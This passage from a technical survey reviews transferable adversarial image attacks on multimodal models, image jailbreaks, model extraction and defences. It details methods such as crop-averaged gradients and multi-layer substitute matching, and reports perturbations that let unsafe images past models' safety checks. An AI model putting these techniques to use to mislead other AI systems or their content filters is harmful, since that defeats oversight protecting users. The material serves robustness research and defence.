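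For example, suppose embeddings have two components, with (1, 0) for a butterfly and (0, 1) for cats on a bed. The attacker moves the butterfly's embedding on the substitute to (0.6, 0.8), which is closer to the cats. If the victim's encoder responds less strongly, so that the embedding moves only to (0.8, 0.6), the victim may still describe a butterfly, or a mixture of both. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found such mixtures in *One Attack to Fool Them All*. When they perturbed a picture of a toy fire engine to resemble geese on water, several models described geese next to a colourful dock or boat.

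A perturbation of the input can transfer between two encoders even if their features differ by a rotation. Nie and colleagues compared two CLIP encoders with the encoders of two open multimodal models, using a measure of whether two networks treat the same inputs as similar. Rotating the features does not affect this measure. Some pairs of layers shortly before the end were more alike than the final layers, which most earlier attacks had used.

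Matching embeddings too closely can overfit the perturbation to the substitute. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, found that matching the whole image to the whole target gave the highest similarity on the substitutes but the worst transfer. Their method, M-Attack, takes a random crop of the perturbed image at each step, enlarges the crop, and matches it to the target, so the perturbation has to carry the target's content in many overlapping regions.

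Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found that the gradients from successive crops were nearly perpendicular, even when the crops shared most of their pixels. They attribute this to the fixed grid of patches in vision transformers, because a small shift of the image changes the content of every patch. Their M-Attack-V2 averages the gradient over K crops. If the gradient from one crop has variance σ², and the deviations of different crops have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is at most

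$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

If the gradients from ten crops had a pairwise correlation of 0.1 (an invented figure), their average would have a variance of 0.19σ², where σ² is the variance of a single crop's gradient. More crops could reduce this further, but never below 0.1σ². In practice, averaging raised the similarity between successive gradients from almost zero to about 0.2.

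### O-Attack

Nie and colleagues report the highest average rates in their comparison of seven attacks for their method, O-Attack. It matches several late layers of the substitutes, uses captions as well as images, and randomly switches off parts of the encoders. It also penalises differences in similarity between substitutes, because a perturbation that works on only one substitute is less likely to work on the victim. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 on two substitutes therefore score worse than 0.5 and 0.5, although the averages are the same.

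The evaluation covered 24 multimodal models and used 1,000 source images with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Each victim model captioned the perturbed image and the target image, and a language model rated the captions' similarity from 0 to 1. An attack counted as a success if the rating was above 0.5. The table gives average success rates over six commercial models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1, Grok, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5.

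| Substitutes | Budget | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four CLIP encoders | 16/255 | 82.2% |
| Three | 16/255 | 81.4% |
| One | 16/255 | 60.0% |
| Three | 12/255 | 67.3% |
| Three | 8/255 | 47.7% |

On the ten models that Nie and colleagues class as frontier commercial models, O-Attack with three encoders had an average success rate of 77.1%, compared with 65.5% for M-Attack-V2 and 36.2% for M-Attack. O-Attack's rates on individual models ranged from 62.3% to 85.7%. Its average on the other 14 models was 81.7%, but it succeeded only 49.2% of the time on one of them, Seed 2.0.

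Some victims were small models from their families. "Gemini 3.1", for example, was a preview of Flash-Lite, so its 80.9% does not describe Google's strongest model. The rates for the two smaller budgets are all whole percentages, which suggests that they come from about 100 images per victim and are less precise than the main results.

The perturbed images also misled victims that answered questions instead of writing captions. Average accuracy on questions about the source images fell from 60.7% to 16.1%. Asking the victim to reason for longer did not reliably protect it. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort. Li and colleagues had found similar results with earlier models, and suggest that this happens because the model reasons in text, after the same image encoder has processed the image.

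### Rates across successive models

Together, the M-Attack papers test similar attacks on several generations of victim models. The table gives success rates for 100 pairs of images with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The papers count a similarity rating above 0.3 as a success, which is a lower threshold than Nie and colleagues use.

| Victim | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 99% |
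| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended reasoning | 35% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% |

Newer models are not consistently harder to fool. OpenAI's models became much more resistant between GPT-5 and GPT-6, while Anthropic's became more vulnerable. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge attacks on the earlier models and GPT-6.1 Sol to judge attacks on the newer ones. A stricter judge could lower the measured success rate, but it would not explain why the rate for Claude rose. The companies may have changed their image encoders, which they do not publish.

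The lower rates on GPT-6 partly reflect the choice of substitutes. When Zhao and colleagues added a small open multimodal model and an image encoder trained without captions to the substitutes, M-Attack-V2's success rate rose to 73% on GPT-6 Astra and 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol. Other changes to the attack helped less. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents FOA-Attack, which matches the features of individual patches as well as the whole image. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, it succeeded 44% of the time on GPT-6 Astra, only slightly more often than M-Attack.

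### Images meant to elicit harmful answers

An attacker may instead want an image that jailbreaks a model, making it answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, optimised such images on open vision-language models and found that they rarely transferred to others. The earlier studies they review had mixed results. One team claimed transfer from three open models to four others. Another team, which had a different goal, attacked two models together and could not demonstrate transfer.

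*Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports some transfer from one open model to older commercial ones, with a budget of 32/255, twice that of the attacks above. The success rate, averaged over four sets of harmful requests, was 17.0% on GPT-4o, 29.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 34.8% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The rate on Gemini varied from 11.4% to 58.7% between sets, so the average depends heavily on which requests the researchers included.

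These low rates are compatible with the high rates for descriptions because the attacks have different goals. To change a description, the attacker only has to change the information that the image encoder passes on. A jailbreak also has to overcome the language model's training to refuse. Companies do this training separately, so a perturbation that gets past one model's refusals may have no effect on another's.

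The substitutes also differ. Encoders trained on captions learn to represent what is in a picture, which any victim that describes pictures must also do. When the attacker optimises an image on a complete vision-language model, the gradient passes through its language model and connecting layers, and the perturbation can exploit details of either. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* found that perturbations of internal features did not transfer between image classifiers, which may explain why images optimised this way transfer badly. A language model receives an image as a set of internal vectors, so an image optimised to control the language model may resemble an attack on internal features.

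Finally, a description can count as a success if it is roughly about the right subject, whereas a jailbreak has to produce an answer that a judge considers harmful. None of these studies varies the goal, the substitute and the success criterion one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

Even when the attacker only wants to change a description, success depends on whether the new description must match a chosen target. In *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026), the proposed attack succeeded on open models 63.3% of the time with a chosen target and 92.1% when any wrong description would do. In a second set of results, apparently for commercial models, the rates were 29.5% and 64.0%. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) sets a stricter goal, a single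 perturbation that makes a model interpret any image as the same target. It reports large improvements over earlier universal attacks on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0.

### Thresholds and automated judges

A success rate for free text depends on how similar two descriptions must be for an attack to count as successful. If three images receive ratings of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.85, the success rate is 100% with a threshold of 0.3, 67% with 0.5 and 33% with 0.8. Nie and colleagues instruct the judge to give a rating between 0.3 and 0.5 when the descriptions share a general theme but differ in content. With a threshold of 0.3, an attack can therefore count as successful even if the victim did not describe the target's main subject.

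Stricter thresholds make the rates much lower. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) tested M-Attack on six closed models. M-Attack's success rates were between 2.1% and 22.4% with a threshold of 0.8, and between 0.2% and 6.4% with 0.9. The paper's own attack reached 17.7% to 54.3% with 0.8. These attacks often make a victim model name the wrong subject, but rarely make it describe the target in full.

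Li and colleagues' keyword test suggests the same. People listed a few keywords for each target image, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and GPT-4o checked which ones matched the victim's description. M-Attack had a 95% success rate on GPT-4o, but GPT-4o's descriptions matched at least one keyword for 82% of images and every keyword for only 13%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was easier to mislead in detail, as its descriptions matched every keyword for 48% of M-Attack-V2's images.

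Automated judges also make mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared language-model judges with human labels for 6,442 responses and found that the judges substantially overestimated how often attacks elicited harmful content. An attack can appear to improve just by producing more responses that a judge wrongly counts as harmful. This finding casts more doubt on jailbreak rates than on description rates, because the study did not test judges that compare captions.

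It is still risky to use the same model as victim and judge, as Zhao and colleagues did with GPT-6.1 Sol. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) uses a judge with a different architecture from the victim's. The judge receives the original image and the victim's answers before and after the attack, but not the perturbed image, which might mislead the judge too.

### Baselines, images and resizing

Some descriptions would match the target by chance, or because the victim makes ordinary mistakes. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), which studies models that match images with text, deals with this by counting only matches that were correct before the attack. The M-Attack papers have no such baseline for descriptions, but the weakest method they compare against, an early one called AttackVLM, provides a rough one. Its success rate was at most 5% on six commercial models, although the models' descriptions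 matched at least one keyword for 11–18% of images. Chance therefore explains little of a 60% success rate, but a noticeable part of the one-keyword results.

Baselines matter more when the victim makes many mistakes without an attack. Nie and colleagues also tested whether perturbed images could get past models that check for unsafe content. GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of the unsafe images before the attack and 9.1% afterwards. The attack raised the share it missed by about 67 percentage points, from 23.7% to 90.9%. For Claude Opus 4.8, detection fell from 65.7% to 1.0%.

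A ten-point difference between two attacks tested on 100 pairs of images is weak evidence that one is better. When Zhao and colleagues repeated their tests with 1,000 pairs instead of 100, M-Attack-V2's success rate fell from 60% to 53% on GPT-6 Astra and from 76% to 61% on GPT-6 Luna. The paper also reports rates of 58% and 72% for Luna on 100 pairs, with what appear to be the same settings. M-Attack-V2 still had a higher success rate than the other attacks on the larger set.

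Most of these studies take their source images from a single 2017 competition, but the attack can also work on other kinds of images. M-Attack-V2 succeeded 83% of the time on Claude 3.7 with chest X-rays, compared with 67% with the competition images. Zhao and colleagues noticed that successful attacks tended to use target images with a neat, central subject, so success rates may be lower for cluttered ones.

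People can sometimes see perturbations made with a budget of 16/255. When Zhao and colleagues asked participants to look for them, the participants identified 42% of the perturbed images and wrongly suspected only 2% of the originals. With a budget of 8/255, participants identified 27%, but M-Attack-V2's success rate on GPT-6 Astra at that budget was only 44%.

Online services may also resize or compress an image before the model receives it. Li and colleagues reduced their source images to 224 × 224 pixels before attacking them. A service has little reason to shrink such small images, so the results may not hold for large photographs. Removing a few rows and columns of pixels made the perturbations that Gurbaxani and Mishra tested ineffective. M-Attack's perturbations should be less sensitive to resizing because the attack uses random cropping and enlarging. Compression has a modest effect.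 After Zhao and colleagues saved the images as JPEG files at a quality setting of 75, M-Attack-V2's success rate fell from 99% to 97% on GPT-4o and from 97% to 82% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Extraction at this scale

None of these attacks uses a substitute trained on the victim's answers. Researchers working on extracting language models have either copied much smaller models or recovered small parts of large ones.

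*Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019) copied models built on BERT, an early language model, for tasks such as answering questions about a passage. In its main experiments, the attacker sent as many queries as there were examples in the victim's training set. The copies were accurate, but in most cases they agreed with the victim only slightly more often than they gave the correct answer, so they had learned the task better than they had learned the victim's particular mistakes. An attacker could not realistically send enough queries to match the amount of training data behind a large commercial model.

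*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) recovered one layer of commercial language models exactly, up to certain symmetries. The final layer multiplies an internal vector h by a matrix W to give one logit for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary:

$$z=Wh$$

If h has 4,000 components and the vocabulary has 100,000 entries (invented figures), every list of logits lies in a space of at most 4,000 dimensions. After collecting enough lists, the attacker can calculate the size of h and reconstruct W, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. The attack works only if the service reveals log-probabilities or lets users adjust the logits. The recovered layer is a small part of the model and includes none of the image encoder, so the attacker cannot use it to compute the gradients needed to perturb an image.

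*Let Them Steal* (2026) describes more recent work on copying a language model's knowledge of one subject or its safety behaviour. An attacker could similarly train an open multimodal model on a victim's image descriptions, but none of the transfer studies here tried this, so they don't measure the resources it would require. Using public encoders requires far fewer resources. O-Attack took about four minutes per image on a single consumer graphics card and sent no queries to the victim before the test.

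## Can a victim model be protected against transferred examples?

Training a victim on adversarial examples can greatly reduce transfer from ordinary substitutes, but it gives less protection against substitutes trained in the same way. Hiding or flattening the victim's gradients helps little, because a transfer attack uses only the substitute's gradients. Query detectors such as PRADA don't help against attackers who use public models as substitutes, because those attackers send the victim no training queries.

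### Hidden gradients

Papernot and colleagues use the term "gradient masking" for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. For example, an owner could replace a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no gradient.

A network's gradients can also become too small to use. Suppose the owner of the small classifier of 3s and 7s multiplies both of its logits by 100. The decision boundary doesn't move, so every adversarial example still works. But an image with g(x) = 6.9 now has g(x) = 690, and its loss gradient contains a factor of e^(−690), or about 10^(−300). A computer using 32-bit numbers rounds this to zero, so the fast gradient sign method has no direction to move in. An attacker who trains a substitute on the victim's labels is unaffected, because the labels haven't changed.

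Defensive distillation works similarly. It trains a network on the probabilities an earlier network outputs, dividing the logits by a temperature during training but not afterwards, so the finished network has much larger logits than usual. Papernot and colleagues distilled MNIST victims at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. Distillation protected the victims when the attacker applied the fast gradient sign method to them directly, but examples made on an undistilled substitute succeeded at every temperature.

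The table gives the attack's success rate on victims trained on fast gradient sign examples, in which each pixel was changed by either 0.15 or 0.3.

| Change used in training | Change used in attack | Examples made on the victim | Examples made on the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

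Transferred examples fooled the victim trained with perturbations of 0.15 more often than examples made with its own gradients. An attacker with full access could also have used the transferred examples, so the direct attack's lower success rate reflects misleading gradients, not real robustness. Training with perturbations of 0.3 nearly stopped transfer at the same attack size. Papernot and colleagues conclude that training against larger perturbations can block their attack, while training against very small ones only masks gradients. But they used the fast gradient sign method for both training and attack, so a stronger attack might also have fooled the victim trained at 0.3.

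*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), by Tramèr and colleagues, explains why training on single-step examples can mask gradients. The network can lower its training loss by making the loss surface bend sharply near each training image. The gradient at the image is then a poor guide for the attack's single step, so the attack produces weak examples. The network does well on these examples but remains vulnerable to stronger ones, including those made on undefended models.

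A failed transfer attack does not prove that a victim is robust either, because the substitute may simply be poor. Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, assume that the attacker can see the victim's logits. The attacker adds random noise of various strengths to the images to be attacked, then trains the substitute to minimise

$$\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big(z^v_j(x_i+r_i)-z^s_j(x_i+r_i)\big)^2$$

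where z^v and z^s are the logits of the victim and the substitute, r_i is the noise, N is the number of noisy images and K is the number of classes. Even when the noise does not change the victim's label, the logits reveal which changes weaken the correct class. The attacker then runs a version of the Carlini and Wagner attack on the substitute and checks its progress on the victim.

Hashemi and colleagues report that their method succeeded against two defences that obscure gradients and two that try to detect adversarial examples, and that it found adversarial examples that two existing black-box attacks could not. However, the method needs logits and repeated queries, so its success does not measure transfer alone.

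### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues formulate adversarial training as a min-max problem. The inner problem is the fixed-budget attack on each image, and the outer problem is to find the model weights θ that make the resulting worst-case loss as low as possible on average:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

For the linear classifier of 3s and 7s, the fast gradient sign method solves the inner problem exactly, so the worst-case loss for a 7 is

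$$\log\big(1+e^{-(g(x)-\epsilon\|w\|_1)}\big)$$

With the earlier figures, the perturbation lowers g(x) by 9.8, from 6.9 to −2.9, and raises the loss from about 0.001 to 2.95. Ordinary training can barely reduce the loss on the original image any further, but adversarial training can still reduce the loss on the perturbed image by increasing g(x) or shrinking the weights. Smaller weights also give the victim a smaller gradient, which limits how much a transferred perturbation can raise its loss.

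For a neural network, training alternates between the two problems. Projected gradient descent finds a strong perturbation for each image, and an ordinary training step then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. Danskin's theorem justifies this for continuously differentiable functions, because it implies that the gradient at the worst perturbation can be used to reduce the worst-case loss. Networks of rectified linear units do not strictly meet this condition, and projected gradient descent may miss the worst perturbation, but Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case loss fell consistently during training.

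### Training on DeepFool examples

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried a simpler version in 2015. They trained their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five extra epochs (passes through the training set) on images perturbed by DeepFool, then used DeepFool to measure the average perturbation needed to change a label. This average increased by about 50% for the MNIST networks and 40% for Network in Network, one of the two CIFAR-10 networks.

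Training on fast gradient sign examples sometimes made the networks less robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that these perturbations were too large, so they tested this by doubling and tripling DeepFool's perturbations, which also made the networks less robust. A large perturbation can make a 1 look like a 7, so training the network to call it a 1 teaches it the wrong label.

The reported gains are weak evidence of robustness because DeepFool was used both to create the training images and to measure the improvement. The networks may have become harder to fool with DeepFool without their decision boundaries moving much further from the images. Each network also trained on the same perturbed images in all five epochs, so the training did not address new weaknesses that arose along the way.

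DeepFool's error also varies enough between robust networks to produce gains of this size. On three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured median distances of 1.02, 1.73 and 1.36 with DeepFool, and 0.76, 0.93 and 1.09 with SuperDeepFool. DeepFool therefore overestimated the distances by at least 25% to 86%, depending on the network. The second network appeared most robust under DeepFool, but the third did under SuperDeepFool.

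Even a real 50% gain in robustness might not stop transfer. If the victim's boundary moves 50% further away and the angles stay the same, the attacker needs a 50% longer perturbation. In the 2015 experiments, the fast gradient sign perturbations were already about 3.5 to 5 times as long as DeepFool's on these networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not test the fine-tuned networks against transferred examples.

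Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues later trained a WRN-28-10 on SuperDeepFool examples and tested it more thoroughly. They trained the network for 200 epochs on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, then for 60 epochs on images with perturbations of l2 norm at most 2.6. The median distance to its decision boundary, measured by SuperDeepFool, was 1.01, compared with 0.09 for an undefended network of the same design.

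They also compared it with a network trained on DDN examples, using AutoAttack, which includes attacks that neither network had trained on. With an l-infinity budget of 8/255, the SuperDeepFool network classified 38.1% of images correctly and the DDN network 29.6%. With an l2 budget of 0.5, the figures were 68.1% and 67.5%. This is better evidence than the 2015 result, but it covers only one pair of networks and 1,000 images. Because the attacker had full access, the test also does not measure how well the network resists transfer.

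### Training on other models' examples

Ensemble adversarial training aims directly at transfer. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, describes how to train a network F this way:

1. Train several other networks, such as F₁, F₂ and F₃, with different settings from F.
2. Use the fast gradient sign method to perturb each training image on each of these networks.
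3. Train F on the perturbed images.

Because adversarial examples often transfer, the perturbed images approximate the worst case for F. F's weights do not affect how the substitute models perturb the images, so F cannot reduce its loss on these images by distorting its own gradients.

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr and colleagues used this method to train two ImageNet networks, Inception v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2. They report greater robustness to both single-step and iterated attacks transferred from networks held out of training. The Inception-ResNet-v2 also won the first round of a 2017 competition on defences, in which the attacking teams had no access to its weights.

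These gains hold mainly against attackers without access to the victim. The team released the winning network after the first round, so later attackers could target it directly. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* notes that R+FGSM can still get past the defence. This attack takes a small random step before following the gradient, which moves the image away from the area where the gradient is most misleading.

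### Substitutes with the same defence

An attacker can also train a substitute with the victim's defence or download a public model that has it. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, from July 2026, tests this for several families of defence. Its experiments on classifiers used four public, adversarially trained ImageNet models and 500 images that all the models under comparison classified correctly. The attack was ten-step projected gradient descent. The table gives its success rate with full access to each victim, and its average success rate when the other three models served as substitutes.

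| Victim | 4/255, full access | 4/255, transferred | 16/255, full access | 16/255, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2% | 7.1% | 88.2% | 37.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 14.2% | 1.7% | 63.0% | 18.7% |
| ViT-B | 42.0% | 9.8% | 95.2% | 47.6% |
| Swin-B | 32.4% | 4.7% | 92.4% | 44.7% |

When the attacker had full access and a budget of 4/255, the victims still classified 58 to 86% of the images correctly. Their accuracy over all ImageNet images would be lower, since the test left out images that any of the models had misclassified before the attack. A stronger attack, such as AutoAttack, might lower it further.

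Adversarial training protected the victim very well against examples made on an ordinary substitute. Examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 with a budget of 4/255 fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time, and OPS, a much stronger transfer attack, raised this to 2.2%. Examples made on adversarially trained substitutes transferred better, but at this budget they still failed more than 90% of the time on average. The classifiers share some weaknesses, but examples that fool one usually do not fool the others, as the paper's subtitle suggests.

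The evidence is stronger for purification, which alters each image before classification to remove any perturbation. The study tested eight purifiers, including blurring, JPEG compression and diffusion models, which add noise to an image and then remove it. Attacks that ignored the purifier succeeded 5 to 33% of the time. The researchers then made examples on a substitute that combined a simplified diffusion purifier with the classifier, averaging the gradient over five random runs at each step. These examples succeeded against the eight purifiers 58 to 96% of the time with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

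But the substitute and all eight victims used the same ResNet-50 classifier, so the attacker already had that part of each system. The study keeps the classifier fixed to isolate the effect of the purifier, and notes that sharing a classifier does not guarantee transfer. Adversarial examples made with a blurring filter in the substitute fooled one diffusion-based victim only 7.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for those made with the diffusion substitute. Keeping the classifier fixed is a fair way to compare purifiers, but it does not measure the risk to a system whose classifier is also private. The rates also include some errors that purification caused without an attack.

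Multimodal models that differed only in their image encoder showed a similar pattern. Examples made with an ordinary CLIP encoder fooled models with adversarially trained encoders at most 0.6% of the time. Examples transferred between adversarially trained encoders succeeded 6.0 to 11.8% of the time, not far below the 12.8 to 13.8% that the attack achieved with full access.

### Do common tests overstate transfer?

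The same study argues that the usual test of transfer, an untargeted attack with a budget of 16/255, is too permissive. A perturbation of that size may damage an image enough to confuse many models, even those that share no specific weaknesses. The researchers therefore prefer an untargeted budget of 4/255, or a targeted attack at 16/255. The table gives average transfer rates from an ordinary ResNet-50 to three other ordinary classifiers.

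| Test | Projected gradient descent | OPS |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 16/255 | 6.2% | 71.9% |
| Untargeted, 4/255 | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| Targeted, 16/255 | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Targeted, 4/255 | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The choice of substitute can matter as much as the attack. Plain projected gradient descent fooled ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time at 16/255 when the substitute was an adversarially trained Swin-B. It fooled them more often than OPS did with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the substitute.

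These results show that transfer rates depend heavily on the test, but they don't show that the high rates come mainly from general damage to the image. A smaller perturbation budget reduces transfer even when two models share a weakness, because in the linear approximation a quarter of the budget produces a quarter of the increase in loss. Comparing attacks with random noise would test for general damage more directly. In Liu and colleagues' 2016 experiments, noise caused far fewer errors than a gradient step of the same size. General damage also cannot easily explain the high targeted transfer that Springer and colleagues' slightly robust substitutes achieved at 16/255.

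Testing with a small perturbation budget is useful for comparing the weaknesses of two models. If attackers can get away with visible changes, the victim model's owner also needs to know how the model performs at 16/255.

### The cost of each defence

The table compares the defences on three costs. A dash means that the studies give no comparable figure.

| Defence | Effect on ordinary accuracy | Extra computation | Transfer from a substitute with the same defence |
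|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on DeepFool examples | Error falls by 0.2 to 2.6 points | One perturbed training set and five epochs | – |
| Training on SuperDeepFool examples | 90.8%, against 94.7% for an undefended network | Up to six rounds of the attack per image, for 60 epochs | – |
| Ensemble adversarial training | Slightly lower than with standard adversarial training | Less per batch than standard adversarial training, but slower to converge | – |
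| Adversarial training with an iterated attack | – | About one extra gradient computation per attack step | 5.8% at 4/255, 37.2% at 16/255 |
| Purification | 2 to 13 points lower | No retraining, but extra work for every input | 58 to 96% at 4/255, with the same classifier |

Fine-tuning on DeepFool examples takes little compute and improved accuracy, but it has the weakest evidence of protection. Adversarial training with a ten-step iterated attack takes roughly eleven times as much compute per batch as ordinary training, since the network needs ten gradients for the attack and one for its weights. Purification avoids that extra training compute but adds computation each time the model runs, and diffusion purifiers can need many denoising steps.

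An owner might also switch between several defences at random, so the attacker does not know which is active. This adds little protection if the same example gets past all of them, as often happened with the purifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* suggests designing defences to have different weaknesses, for example by making their gradients less similar, but it does not test such defences.
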